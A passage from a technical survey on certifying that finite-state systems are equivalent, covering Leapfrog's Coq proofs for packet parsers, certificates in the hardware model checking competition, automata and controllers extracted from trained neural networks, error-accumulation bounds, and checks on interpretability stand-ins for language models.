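An error in a clerk or expert can make the checker reject a good certificate or search forever, but it can't make a false claim pass. Clerks and experts only add conditions to the inference rules, and every step must still follow those rules. Deleting the certificate and the added conditions from a finished proof leaves an ordinary proof of the same claim. Anyone can therefore define a new certificate format without adding to the code that must be trusted. The inference rules, the formal statement of the claim, and the program that applies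 the rules still have to be correct. Heath and Miller built a prototype of this program in Bedwyr, a logic programming system.

### Leapfrog

For systems too large to list, checkers usually rely on a solver, a large and highly optimised program. *Leapfrog* (Doenges, Kappé and colleagues, 2022) combined solvers with Coq to compare network packet parsers. A parser is the part of a router or firewall that divides an incoming packet into fields and decides whether to accept it. Leapfrog searches for a bisimulation between two parsers and, if it succeeds, produces a Coq theorem that they accept the same packets.

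In one example, a packet contains a list of 32-bit labels followed by a 64-bit field. A bit in each label shows whether it is the last. One parser reads one label at a time, and a faster one reads two. If the first label the faster parser reads is the last in the list, it has also read half of the 64-bit field and must move those bits to the right place.

These two parsers have about 10³⁸ joint states if you count the contents of their variables, so Leapfrog describes the relation with formulas. It also leaves out the steps where both parsers are only collecting bits. This up-to technique, which Doenges and colleagues call leaps, has its own soundness proof in Coq. Without leaps, their smallest test case took 42 minutes instead of less than one minute.

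The table shows some of their results. The number of states is the total for both parsers, and the third column gives the total size of their variables.

| Parsers compared | States | Bits | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple parser and a version with rearranged states | 5 | 136 | 7 s | 0.7 GB |
| One label or two at a time | 5 | 160 | 4 min | 3 GB |
| Two parsers for fields of variable length | 30 | 632 | 16 h | 406 GB |
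| Campus router and itself | 22 | 2,144 | 3.6 h | 66 GB |
| Data-centre switch and itself | 30 | 2,944 | 23 h | 405 GB |
| Core router and itself | 22 | 2,536 | stopped after 21 h | ran out at 500 GB |
| Gateway router and its compiled version | 30 | 3,148 | 12 h | 350 GB |

The rows that compare a parser with itself measure only the time and memory a proof takes, since the equivalence is obvious. Most of the memory holds the proof that Coq will check. Leapfrog still takes much less time than manual work. Doenges and colleagues had spent two weeks proving the first case by hand.

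Leapfrog records the solver's answers as axioms, which Coq accepts without proof, so an accepted theorem depends on the solver and on the plugin that translates formulas into the solver's format. It also depends on Coq's own checker and on the definitions of parsers and equivalence. Doenges and colleagues report one bug in the plugin, which had recorded failed queries as "unsatisfiable". Coq could check the solver's reasoning if the solver supplied a proof, but the existing tools for this were too slow or lacked features that Leapfrog needed.

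### Certificates in a competition

A hardware model checker is a program that tries to prove that a circuit never reaches a bad state, or to find a run that reaches one. For two circuits joined in a miter, the bad states are those in which their outputs differ. The Hardware Model Checking Competition first required certificates in 2024 (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*).

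If the model checker finds a bad run, the certificate is that run, and the competition's checker simulates it. If the model checker proves the circuit safe, the certificate is a witness circuit in a later version of the format described earlier. Certifaiger now checks it with the same quick extra test as before and five solver queries, two about the witness circuit's invariant and three about its link to the original circuit.

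The competition used 319 circuits. Checking all the certificates from the winner, rIC3, added 34% to its total running time. For the other participants, the increase ranged from 2% to 66%. More than 80% of the witness circuits were less than twice the size of the original. The largest had over seven million gates, while its original had fewer than 2,000, but checking it took less than 15 minutes.

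Even with certificates, the winner, rIC3, was competitive with ABC, which had dominated earlier competitions but couldn't take part because it doesn't produce certificates. Froleyks and colleagues compared the two on the same circuits, using older computers and a limit of one hour per circuit. The 2020 version of ABC solved 227 circuits, and rIC3 solved 242 with certificate checking included in its time.

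The certificates exposed many errors. Before the competition, the organisers tested the model checkers on many randomly generated circuits, and every model checker produced invalid certificates at first. The developers fixed many of the bugs, but 44 of the 1,536 certificates in the competition were still invalid. An invalid certificate doesn't always mean a wrong answer, but in eight cases a model checker reported a bad run in a circuit that other model checkers had proved safe. Without certificates, the organisers would have had to decide which result to trust.

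*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that 9 of 992 safety certificates and 23 of 833 bad runs were incorrect in the tracks for circuits described bit by bit. Solving those problems took 900 hours, and checking the certificates took 33. Safety certificates were not yet mandatory for circuits described in terms of whole numbers and arrays.

Nobody has yet proved Certifaiger correct, and Froleyks and colleagues call for a fully verified checker. Certifaiger also relies on the SAT solver Kissat. A simpler solver would be easier to trust but might be far too slow. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) tested the older solver MiniSat on some of the competition's certificates. For one circuit that rIC3 had proved safe in 14 minutes, MiniSat needed more than ten hours for each of two queries.

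A fast solver can also be used without being trusted if a separate program checks its proofs. For almost a decade, the SAT competitions have required solvers to give a proof whenever they report that a formula can't be true. Another option is to have a proof assistant check the model checker's reasoning, as *Certifying rlive* (Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) does with PVS for claims about what must eventually happen.

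### The description and the system in use

Suppose an engineer copies a device's transition table by hand and writes that state 5 moves to state 0 on input 1, when the device moves to a seventh state. The checker will accept the usual six pairs, but the proof is about a different machine. Programs that produce descriptions can make similar mistakes.

This problem can arise in Leapfrog's comparison of the gateway router's parser with its compiled version. A compiler had turned the parser into a table for the hardware. Doenges and colleagues wrote a script to turn the table back into a parser that Leapfrog could read, and repaired some of the result by hand. Leapfrog then proved the repaired parser equivalent to the original. If the script or the repairs had hidden a compiler error, the proof would not have revealed it. Leapfrog's model also omits some features of real parsers, including checksum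 calculations and memory that persists between packets.

*Circuit-Based Program Verification* (Chien, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates C programs into circuits so that hardware model checkers can analyse them. The tool could translate more than 70% of over 16,000 verification tasks. When a model checker finds an unsafe run, the tool translates it back so that other tools can check it against the C code, which may expose a translation error. A proof that the circuit is safe provides no run to check in this way, so the translation has to be correct for the proof to apply to the C program.

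One remedy is to prove the translation correct. In *Formal Methods for NFA Equivalence*, Hemaspaandra and Narváez translate the question of whether two nondeterministic automata differ into a logical formula, and they verify key parts of this translation in Isabelle. If the automata differ, an input that one accepts and the other rejects can also be extracted from the solver's certificate. Running both automata on that input confirms the difference, even if the translation is wrong.

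A separating input is generally easier to trust than an equivalence certificate, because we can try it on the real devices. For equivalence, it helps to check a description as close as possible to the final product, such as the compiled circuit instead of the design. Tests that compare the description with the device can catch crude errors but can miss rare ones. Mismatches between the description and the device are particularly important for finite-state systems extracted from neural networks, which a later section covers.

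### Inputs that nobody considered

The six pairs for the two counters cover every sequence of 0s and 1s. Suppose the real devices also have a reset button, which returns the modulo-6 counter to state 0 but has no effect on the three-state counter. After a 1 and then a reset, the modulo-6 counter outputs "yes" and the three-state counter outputs "no". The certificate is valid, but it doesn't cover this sequence because it only covers the inputs 0 and 1.

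The Isabelle theorem prevents one form of this mistake by requiring the list of tested letters to include every letter in either expression. If a checker tested only the letter a, the single pair (a\*, (a + b)\*) would pass, although only the second expression matches b. Letters that appear in neither expression can't cause a difference, because neither expression matches any sequence that contains them.

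Real devices can also receive inputs that their designers didn't expect. Doenges and colleagues describe a commercial router that sent some packets through its processing steps more than once, depending on an internal variable. The manufacturer's code normally set this variable, but a malformed packet could set it instead and circulate forever. An attacker could use such packets to overload the router. A proof that covered only well-formed packets would have missed this.

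A parser's result can also depend on values left in memory, for example when it bases a decision on a field that is missing from the current packet. Leapfrog treats these initial values as part of the input. In one case, it proved that a parser accepts the same packets regardless of the initial values.

Sometimes two systems are equivalent only under an assumption about their inputs. Doenges and colleagues compared a strict parser, which rejects packets of unknown types, with a lenient one that treats them as a known type. They used Leapfrog to prove the two equivalent, assuming that a separate filter discards the packets that only the lenient parser accepts. If someone removes the filter, the proof no longer applies to the network.

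The competition's circuits can encode such assumptions as constraints that every step of a run must satisfy. A constraint that is too strict excludes runs that can really happen. A contradictory constraint excludes every run, so any circuit counts as safe and a valid certificate is easy to produce. Using the solver to look for a run that satisfies the constraint would expose the contradiction, but it wouldn't show that the constraint allows every input the device will receive.

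## Certifying a finite-state description extracted from a neural network

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one symbol at a time. Between symbols it stores a list of numbers called its hidden state. It uses the hidden state and the next symbol to compute a new hidden state and an output. The formulas for this contain numbers called weights, which training changes step by step to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Nobody decides in advance what a particular hidden state will mean.

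A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a network has finitely many possible hidden states. With fixed weights and deterministic arithmetic, the network is therefore a finite-state system, but it has far too many states to list. The common 32-bit format has about 4.3 billion finite values, so a hidden state of 11 numbers has about 10¹⁰⁶ possible values, and one of 100 numbers has about 10⁹⁶³.

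In extraction, researchers look for a much smaller system by treating similar hidden states as one. Since the early 1990s, they have extracted automata from recurrent networks by clustering hidden states, merging states and making queries, as Dhayalkar (2026) recounts in *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata*.

### States that merge during training

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied networks trained on the parity task, where the correct output is 1 if the input so far contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Two states are enough for this task. Some networks trained only on short sequences were still correct on sequences of 10,000 symbols.

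Van Rossem and Saxe extracted a system by recording the hidden state after each input sequence and treating two hidden states as the same if they were closer than a small threshold. They found the transitions by tracking which state each symbol led to from each state. The extracted system is complete when every transition leads to a state already found.

They trained a network with 100 numbers in its hidden state on all sequences of up to ten symbols, and repeated the extraction throughout training. At first, the extracted system had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for each training sequence, as if the network had memorised each answer separately. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until every transition led to an existing state. The errors on sequences of all lengths then dropped suddenly and at the same time.

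Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to similar hidden states producing similar outputs. If two sequences require the same outputs from then on, and the network is already correct after one of them, moving the hidden state of the other closer to the correct one reduces the error. In their simplified model of training, two hidden states merge only if the required outputs agree on every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition. The model also predicts that merging needs enough training data and small initial weights, and the experiments confirmed this.

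Many pairs that could have merged did not, so the final system had far more than two states. Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity system.

The results were less clear for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging of hidden states, but they found a similar pattern in the numbers that determine how strongly each input position affects the others.

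### How much training data guarantees equivalence

Van Rossem and Saxe also claim that if the learned system is finite and fits the training data, it must be equivalent to the task's own system, as long as the data include all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's system. For parity, that length would be two.

This is not enough. Suppose a system with states 0, 1 and 2 counts the 1s in the input, stays in state 2 once it gets there, and outputs 1 only in state 1. It is correct on all seven sequences of at most two symbols, but after 111 it outputs 0 instead of 1. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that the training data reach every reachable state. They do in this example, but no training sequence makes the system read a 1 in state 2.

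A correct bound must depend on the number of states in both systems, as the earlier bound of m + n − 2 symbols does. The parity system has n = 2 states, so a learned system with m states is correct on every sequence if it is correct on all sequences of up to m symbols. Training data containing every sequence of up to ten symbols therefore rule out every wrong system with at most ten states, but not an 11-state system that counts the 1s correctly up to ten and then stops counting.

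The mistake doesn't affect the result for the extracted system, because all of that system's states are listed. Reducing it to the two-state parity system proves that the two systems are equivalent, regardless of the training data.

### Controllers that work on a grid

In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (November 2026), Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion extracted finite-state systems from networks trained on arithmetic and proved that they follow the intended algorithms on inputs of every length.

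Each network controls a head that moves around an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, the head reads the symbol in its cell, and the controller either stops or chooses a symbol to write there and a direction to move. To add 101 and 11, for example, the head starts at the first digit of "101+11" and works through the numbers digit by digit, using nearby cells for notes. The grid provides the memory, so a controller with a few states can handle numbers of any length. The controller is a Mealy machine, because its action depends on both its state and the symbol it has read.

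Papazov and colleagues designed an expert controller by hand for each task and recorded some of its runs. The records contain the symbol read, the symbol written and the movement at each step, but not the expert's states. They trained the networks to predict the expert's next action. The table shows the training data and the longest test inputs for one successful network per task.

| Task | Expert's states | Training runs | Longest training input | Longest test input |
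|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 25 | 3 digits per number | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 250 | 3 digits per number | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 100 | 5 digits per number | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 10,000 | 5 digits per number | 1,000 digits |
| Running any program | 15 | 75 | 5 symbols | 500 symbols |

In the last task, the grid contains an input and a description of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer program. The controller has to run that program on the input. Training used five programs, and the tests used these and five others.

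For each symbol x, the networks have three weight matrices, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. If h is the hidden state, the new hidden state is A[x]h, the scores for the possible symbols to write are B[x]h, and the scores for the possible movements are C[x]h. The controller chooses the highest-scoring symbol and movement. This design can represent any finite-state controller with d states using a hidden state of d numbers, where the number for the current state is 1 and the others are 0. Each column of A[x] then has a single 1 that marks the next state. In a second version of the design, each column of A[x] contains probabilities that add up to 1.

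The successful decimal networks chose the right action at all 50,070,010 steps needed to add two numbers that each consist of 5,000 nines. But passing a random test did not always mean that a network's method was correct. Papazov and colleagues trained nine networks for binary addition with different training schedules. All nine passed the tests on random 5,000-digit numbers, but four failed when all the digits within each number were the same.

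### Why longer tests don't settle the question

A network trained on every possible short input could still learn the wrong algorithm. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller for binary addition and a 38-state controller for binary multiplication. Both controllers reproduce every expert run within the training lengths but stop too early on some longer inputs.

Several of the networks had enough numbers in their hidden states to represent these wrong controllers. Of the 12 larger networks that used the probability version, ten still passed all the length tests. Training seems to favour rules that continue to work on longer inputs, but Papazov and colleagues leave open why and how reliably it does so.

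For two listed finite-state systems, we can calculate a test length L such that if the systems behave identically on all inputs of up to L symbols, they behave identically on all inputs. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate such an L for every pair of controllers that use an unbounded grid.

The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops (the halting problem). For any program, we can build two controllers that each carry out k steps of the program on the grid when given an input of k symbols. Their actions are identical during these steps. They then end with different actions if the program stops within the k steps, and with the same action otherwise. The two controllers therefore behave identically on all inputs exactly when the program never stops.

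Suppose an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length L for these controllers. We could then run both on the finitely many inputs of up to L symbols. Every run ends, so we would find out whether the controllers ever differ, and therefore whether the program ever stops. This would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

The earlier bound still applies if we ignore the grid and compare the controllers on arbitrary sequences of symbols. If they agree on all such sequences, they also agree on the grid. But a controller can only read what the input and its own earlier actions have put on the grid, so many sequences never occur. Two controllers can differ on sequences that never occur and still behave the same on the grid.

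A sufficient length exists for any particular pair of controllers, and it may be possible to prove that the pair is equivalent. The proof has to use what is known about those two controllers and how they use the grid.

### Two ways to extract a controller

Papazov and colleagues used one extraction method for each version of their design. For the ordinary version, they ran the trained network on sample inputs and recorded its hidden states and actions. They then grouped the hidden states as follows:

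1. Connect any two hidden states whose distance is at most ε, and treat each connected group as one state.
2. If a group takes two different actions on the same symbol, halve ε and start again.
3. If a group moves to several groups on the same symbol, merge those groups and repeat the checks.

Step 3 uses the same reasoning as Hopcroft and Karp's merging algorithm. The finished system reproduces all the recorded runs. If a state never read a symbol in those runs, it has no transition for that symbol. Finally, Hopcroft's algorithm merges states that behave alike, but only if they have transitions for the same symbols.

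For binary multiplication, 100 sample inputs gave a controller with 70 states. Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to 61, but the expert has only 32. Missing transitions are one reason for such differences. For example, in the controller extracted for binary addition, the start state and the state after the first digit treat 0 and 1 the same way. But the start state has no transition for the plus sign, because no input begins with a plus sign, while the other state does have one. The reduction therefore keeps the two states separate.

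For the version with probabilities, Papazov and colleagues continued training with a penalty on uncertainty. For a column with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the penalty is 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …). It is 0.5 for two equally likely options, 0.18 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when one option has probability 1. They increased the penalty's weight from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ over 5,000 training updates, which brought one probability close to 1 in almost every column. They then used the most likely option in each column as the next state, the symbol to write or the movement.

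This method produced a 52-state controller for binary multiplication, with a transition for every symbol in every state. It produced no controller for decimal arithmetic because this version of the network failed to learn even small sets of decimal examples.

Both methods require access to the network's internals. If we can only send the network inputs and observe its outputs, we usually get a weaker guarantee that the extracted system matches it. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extracts automata that can store numbers and compare them with later ones. The method can prove exactly whether a small change to an input would alter the automaton's answer. But it shows only that, with high probability, the automaton and the network differ on at most a small share of inputs drawn from a chosen distribution.

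### How the expert multiplies

The certificate for binary multiplication compares the 61-state extracted controller with the 32-state expert. The expert multiplies in three stages. The table shows the grid when the expert multiplies binary 11 by 11 (3 times 3 in decimal).

| Stage | Row | Col. −2 | Col. −1 | Col. 0 | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | | | 1 | 1 | × | 1 | 1 |
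| After copying | 0 | | | 1 | 1 | × | 1 | 1 |
| | 1 | | 1 | 1 | × | 1 | | |
| After multiplying | 0 | | 0 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| After adding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | | |

The expert copies the input down the grid, moving each copy one column to the left and leaving out the last digit of the second number. This gives one row for each digit of that number. The expert then replaces each row with the first number multiplied by the row's last digit, and adds the rows from top to bottom. The result is 1001, or 9.

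### The 67 phases

An ordinary relation between the states of the two controllers would have to cover every symbol in every state, including symbols that can't appear at that point. Papazov and colleagues therefore divide the expert's runs into 67 phases. Each phase has an expert state, a description of the situation, and a list of the symbols the head can read there, with the next phase for each symbol. The certificate assigns one state of the extracted controller to each phase. The table shows the first four phases, in which the head moves right across the input.

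| Phase | Expert's state | Extracted state | Possible symbols and next phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: first digit of the first number | 0 | 0 | digit: 1 |
| 1: rest of the first number | 0 | 1 | digit: 1; ×: 2 |
| 2: first digit of the second number | 0 | 2 | digit: 3 |
| 3: rest of the second number | 0 | 3 | digit: 3; blank: 4 |

For each phase and possible symbol, a program checks that both controllers write the same symbol, make the same move, and go to the two states assigned to the next phase. In phase 3, for example, both controllers leave a blank unchanged and move left. The expert then goes to state 1 and the extracted controller to state 4, the states assigned to phase 4. The certificate requires 130 of these checks.

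In the table, one expert state corresponds to four extracted states. In other phases, one extracted state corresponds to several expert states. For example, the expert moves right across a finished row in state 15 during the multiplication stage and in state 21 during the addition stage, while the extracted controller uses state 22 for both. It doesn't need to store the stage, because the head soon reads a × if there is another row to multiply, and no × remains on the grid during the addition stage. There is therefore no state map in either direction, so the certificate has to be a relation.

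### Proving that the phases cover every run

The 130 checks cover only the symbols listed for each phase. In state 0, for example, the extracted controller has no transition for a blank, so the certificate would be useless if a run could begin on one. A separate proof shows that every valid run follows the listed phases. It uses descriptions of the grid that hold for two numbers of any length. If we number the rows from 0, they include the following:

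- After the copying stage, row i contains the first number, a × and the second number without its last i digits.
- After the multiplication stage, row i contains the product of the first number and one digit of the second, with an extra 0 in front.
- Once the expert has added rows 0 to k, row k contains their sum and all rows above it are blank.

The proof establishes these inductive invariants row by row.

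The extra 0 matters when the expert has to carry a 1. In the example, the rightmost column gives 1. The next gives 1 + 1, so the expert writes 0 and carries 1. The column after that gives 0 + 1 + 1, so it again writes 0 and carries 1. The upper row has no digits left, but the lower row still has the extra 0 at its left end. Adding the carry turns this 0 into a 1, with nothing left to carry.

The phase for this last step lists 0 as the only possible symbol, so the certificate contains no check for a 1 or a blank. The invariants show that the head can't read either one there, because each new row extends one column further left than the sum above it and begins with a 0.

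The rest of the proof is the earlier induction with the grid included. While the two controllers have the same grid and head position, they read the same symbol, which is on the current phase's list. The finite checks guarantee that they then take the same action and go to the states for the next phase. The controllers therefore behave identically and stop at the same time for any two non-empty binary numbers. The invariants also show that the final row contains the correct product.

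GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI, generated the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified them. They also published the programs that carry out the finite checks, but these programs don't check the argument that the phases cover every run. Anyone who doesn't want to rely on the researchers' verification has to read that argument or write it in a proof assistant.

### The eight certificates

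Papazov and colleagues produced eight certificates of this kind. In the table, "clustering" means grouping hidden states, and "sharpening" means making the probabilities nearly certain.

| Task | Extraction | Extracted states | Phases | Pairs of a phase and a state | Finite checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | Clustering | 22 | 27 | 28 | 50 |
| Binary addition | Sharpening | 17 | 27 | 30 | 52 |
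| Binary multiplication | Clustering | 61 | 67 | 67 | 130 |
| Binary multiplication | Sharpening | 52 | 94 | 109 | 201 |
| Decimal addition | Clustering | 52 | 59 | 60 | 266 |
| Decimal multiplication | Clustering | 182 | 207 | 208 | 1,509 |
| Running any program | Clustering | 44 | 92 | 96 | 160 |
| Running any program | Sharpening | 28 | 91 | 93 | 162 |

If the extracted controller can be in different states during the same phase, there are more pairs than phases, and the certificate has to check each of those states. For example, one phase has three possible states in the 17-state controller for binary addition.

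The checks take far less time than the tests. A single test that multiplies two 1,000-digit numbers whose digits are all nines takes 15,012,991 steps and covers only that pair. The 1,509 checks for decimal multiplication, together with the invariants, cover all pairs.

The two certificates in the last rows prove that the extracted controllers correctly run every Turing machine with binary inputs, on every non-empty input. This includes programs far larger than the five used in training. If a program never stops, the extracted controller and the expert take the same actions forever.

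All eight certificates are about the extracted controllers, and they apply to the networks themselves only under further assumptions.

### Extracting formulas instead of states

*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, November 2026) also proves the link between the network and the extracted description. Hara and Watanabe trained networks to answer questions about family trees and graphs. One network had to decide whether a person has a father, and another whether a path of at most six edges leads from one point of a graph to another. The trees and graphs can be any size, so there are infinitely many possible inputs, but the networks apply a fixed number of steps to each input instead of reading a sequence.

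Their program extracts a logical formula instead of a finite-state system. It divides all possible inputs into cases and, for each case, calculates a range that must contain the network's final value. A value of at least 0 means "yes" and a negative value means "no". In one network that answers whether a person has a father in the family tree, the value is between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for everyone without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for everyone with one. The extracted formula is therefore "there is someone who is this person's father", and it matches the network's answer for every family tree. This proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas a real computer rounds its results.

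The program then tries to prove that the extracted formula is equivalent to the intended one. It succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on ten main tasks and in 22 of 40 on four supporting tasks. Of the other 44 attempts, 18 produced a counterexample and 26 were inconclusive because the extracted formulas contained constructions the method can't compare.

One successful network for the six-edge question learned a different formula from the intended one. Its formula checks for a path of at most two edges followed by one of at most four, while the intended formula has the two parts in the opposite order. The program proved that the two formulas always give the same answer.

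As with the grid controllers, some wrong networks passed every test. In 108 attempts, the network made no errors on the validation and test data, but the program could prove only 96 of these correct. At least two of the other 12 were wrong. They had to decide whether a point in a graph has exactly one or exactly two outgoing edges, but their formulas also required the graph to contain a point that isn't red, so they gave wrong answers for graphs in which every point is red.

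Hara and Watanabe also tested what happens when the check is weaker than a full proof. They did ten training runs on each of two simple tasks, reversing the edges of a graph and making them two-way. Whenever a check found an error, they used that error for further training. The full equivalence check accepted 13 of the 20 networks, all of them correct. A check that looked for errors on eight small graphs accepted 17, of which two were wrong. A check of only some of the required properties accepted all 20, of which 12 were wrong.

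## Inexact matches and guarantees about the network itself

The eight certificates for the grid controllers apply only to the extracted controllers, so a network could still behave differently on a run that nobody recorded. Papazov and colleagues state an assumption for each of their two extraction methods that would rule this out. They prove that the assumptions are sufficient and report measurements that support them, but they don't prove that any of their networks satisfies the assumptions.

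### If the extracted graph never changes

The assumption for clustering is graph stability, which means that adding more valid runs to the sample never changes the extracted graph of states and transitions, apart from the state names.

This is sufficient because clustering always reproduces the runs it starts from. If we add any run of the network to the sample, the new graph reproduces that run. By assumption, the new graph is the same as the old one, so the old one already reproduced it. The extracted controller therefore takes the same actions as the network on every valid input, and its certificate applies to the network too. If a run never ends, the argument applies to every finite part of it.

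Papazov and colleagues added sample runs one at a time and recorded when the graph reached its final form.

| Task | Sample runs | Graph final after run |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 100 | 4 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 42 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 143 |
| Decimal multiplication | 2,000 | 1,870 |
| Running any program | 100 | 23 |

This is weak evidence for decimal multiplication, where only 130 runs followed the last change. A graph can stay the same for a long time just because the next new transition is rare.

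The assumption is also almost as strong as the conclusion, since it implies that the network never does anything new. It is even stronger in one respect, because a hidden state that landed between two groups could join them and change the graph even if the network's actions were still correct.

### If hidden states stay near their ideal positions

For the networks with probabilities, Papazov and colleagues make a more informative assumption, that what they call leakage is at most ε at every step of every valid run. Leakage is the sum of the absolute differences between the network's hidden state and the ideal one, which has a 1 for the controller's current state and 0s elsewhere. For example, if a trained network has 0.9, 0.1 and 0 instead of 1, 0 and 0, the leakage is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

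The readout margin μ is the smallest amount by which the correct action's score exceeds any other action's score when the hidden state is ideal. The rounding error in any score is at most ρ. If μ > ε + 2ρ, the network always takes the same actions as the extracted controller.

The proof considers one step at a time. A score is a sum of hidden numbers multiplied by probabilities, and two probabilities differ by at most 1, so leakage can reduce the correct action's lead by at most ε. Rounding can lower the correct score by ρ and raise another score by ρ. The lead is still positive, so the network chooses the correct action. This keeps its grid identical to the extracted controller's grid, so both read the same symbol next and the same argument applies to the next step. For example, if μ = 0.96, ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.001, the lead is always at least 0.96 − 0.2 − 0.002 = 0.758.

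We can calculate μ from the network's weights. After sharpening, the most likely option in every column had a probability above 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in the two arithmetic networks, and above 1 − 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ in the network that runs any program, so μ is almost 1. ε is harder to establish because it must hold for runs of any length. Probabilities this close to 1 limit the error from each step, but errors can accumulate over many steps.

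### How small errors accumulate

Let d be the largest error that one step adds, and let L be the network's sensitivity. If two hidden states are a distance r apart and read the same symbol, the next hidden states are at most Lr apart. If the error after n steps is eₙ, then

eₙ₊₁ ≤ L·eₙ + d

Starting from an error of 0, the bound is d after one step, d + Ld after two, and d + Ld + L²d after three. After n steps it is

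d(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

If L is less than 1, this sum stays below d/(1 − L) for runs of any length. If L is 1, it equals nd, and if L is greater than 1, it grows exponentially. The table shows the bound for d = 0.001.

| Sensitivity | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| L = 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| L = 1.1 | 0.016 | 138 | 2.5 × 10³⁹ |

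If the total error stays below the readout margin, an approximate match between hidden states guarantees exactly equal outputs. This is the most useful case because a bound on the error in one step then guarantees equal outputs on every input sequence.

However, L can't be below 1 everywhere in a network that has to retain information indefinitely. If it were, any two hidden states would move closer together as the network read the same symbols, until they were indistinguishable. L can still be below 1 near each ideal position, so that small errors shrink while the positions stay apart.

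The networks with probabilities don't have this property. Each column of their transition matrices sums to 1, which makes L exactly 1 when we measure distance by summing absolute differences. In the sharpened arithmetic networks, each step adds an error of up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the bound reaches the readout margin after about four million steps. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers can take about 15 million steps, so the bound gives no guarantee for runs that long.

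In some tasks, the errors do accumulate. Suppose a network of this kind implements the modulo-6 counter, but on input 1 it moves to the next state with probability 0.999 and stays where it is with probability 0.001. It gives the more probable output. As it reads more ones, the probabilities of the six states all approach 1/6. Only two of the states output "yes", so "no" eventually becomes the more probable output every time. After about 765 ones, the network outputs "no" where the counter outputs "yes", and from then on it always outputs "no". If the probability of staying is a thousand times smaller, the same failure happens after about 766,000 ones.

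Other controllers can recover from leaked probability. If two states move to the same state on some symbol, reading that symbol puts any probability that leaked from one to the other back in the correct state. The counter never recovers this way, because each input sends different states to different states.

Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 would avoid the problem, since there would be no leakage. But such a network would just be the extracted controller written as matrices.

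### Merging the nodes of a network

Earlier work applied bisimulation to the nodes of a network instead of its hidden states. In *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, Prabhakar (2021) considered feedforward networks, whose nodes form a fixed number of layers. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant called its bias, and applies an activation function to the sum.

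Two nodes can share a class if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each class in the previous layer. Suppose two nodes always have equal values. One node in the next layer receives them with weights 1 and 3, and another receives them with weights 2 and 2. Both totals are 4, so the two receiving nodes also have equal values. If no class combines input nodes or output nodes, the quotient gives exactly the same outputs as the original for every input. A splitting algorithm finds the coarsest such partition.

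Since many networks have few nodes that match exactly, Prabhakar also allowed biases and total weights within a class to differ by up to δ. Unlike equality, being within δ isn't transitive, so there may be no single coarsest partition. For example, with δ = 0.2, nodes with total weights of 0.8 and 1.0 can share a class, and so can nodes with 1.0 and 1.2, but all three can't.

The reduced network's outputs are now only close to the original's. If the values entering a layer have an error of at most ε, those leaving it have an error of at most aε + b. For common activation functions, a is the number of nodes in the previous layer times the largest weight, and b is proportional to δ. The proof also allows the error to double between layers, which leads to a bound after k layers of

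b((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1)

This bound has the same form as the one for long runs, with 2a in place of L. With 100 nodes per layer and a largest weight of 0.1, a is 10, and five layers multiply b by 168,421. The actual error may be far smaller, but the paper contains no experiments that measure it.

### Stand-ins for parts of a language model

Newer methods calculate bounds for particular networks and inputs, which can make the bounds much tighter. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does this for the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret language models. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's internals how it computes its outputs. The layers of a language model are hard to read directly, so researchers train these simpler networks to stand in for them. A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's hidden numbers into a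 long list of features, few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the hidden numbers from these features. A transcoder uses similar features to approximate the output of one part of a layer. Each feature has a short description, such as "mold growth and health implications", and researchers treat the active features as an account of what the model is computing. This account may be wrong if the simpler network doesn't match the model.

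Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the part it replaces if, for every hidden state in a given set, each of its output numbers is within δ of the original's. They built a set for each test sentence by replacing words with synonyms or having a language model rephrase the text, then taking the smallest box that contained all the resulting hidden states. Their verifier calculates a region that contains every possible difference between the two outputs, which gives an upper bound on the largest difference. Searching the box for hidden states where the outputs differ widely gives a lower bound.

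The table shows the median bounds for an autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta.

| Change to the text before the word studied | Mismatch found by search | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
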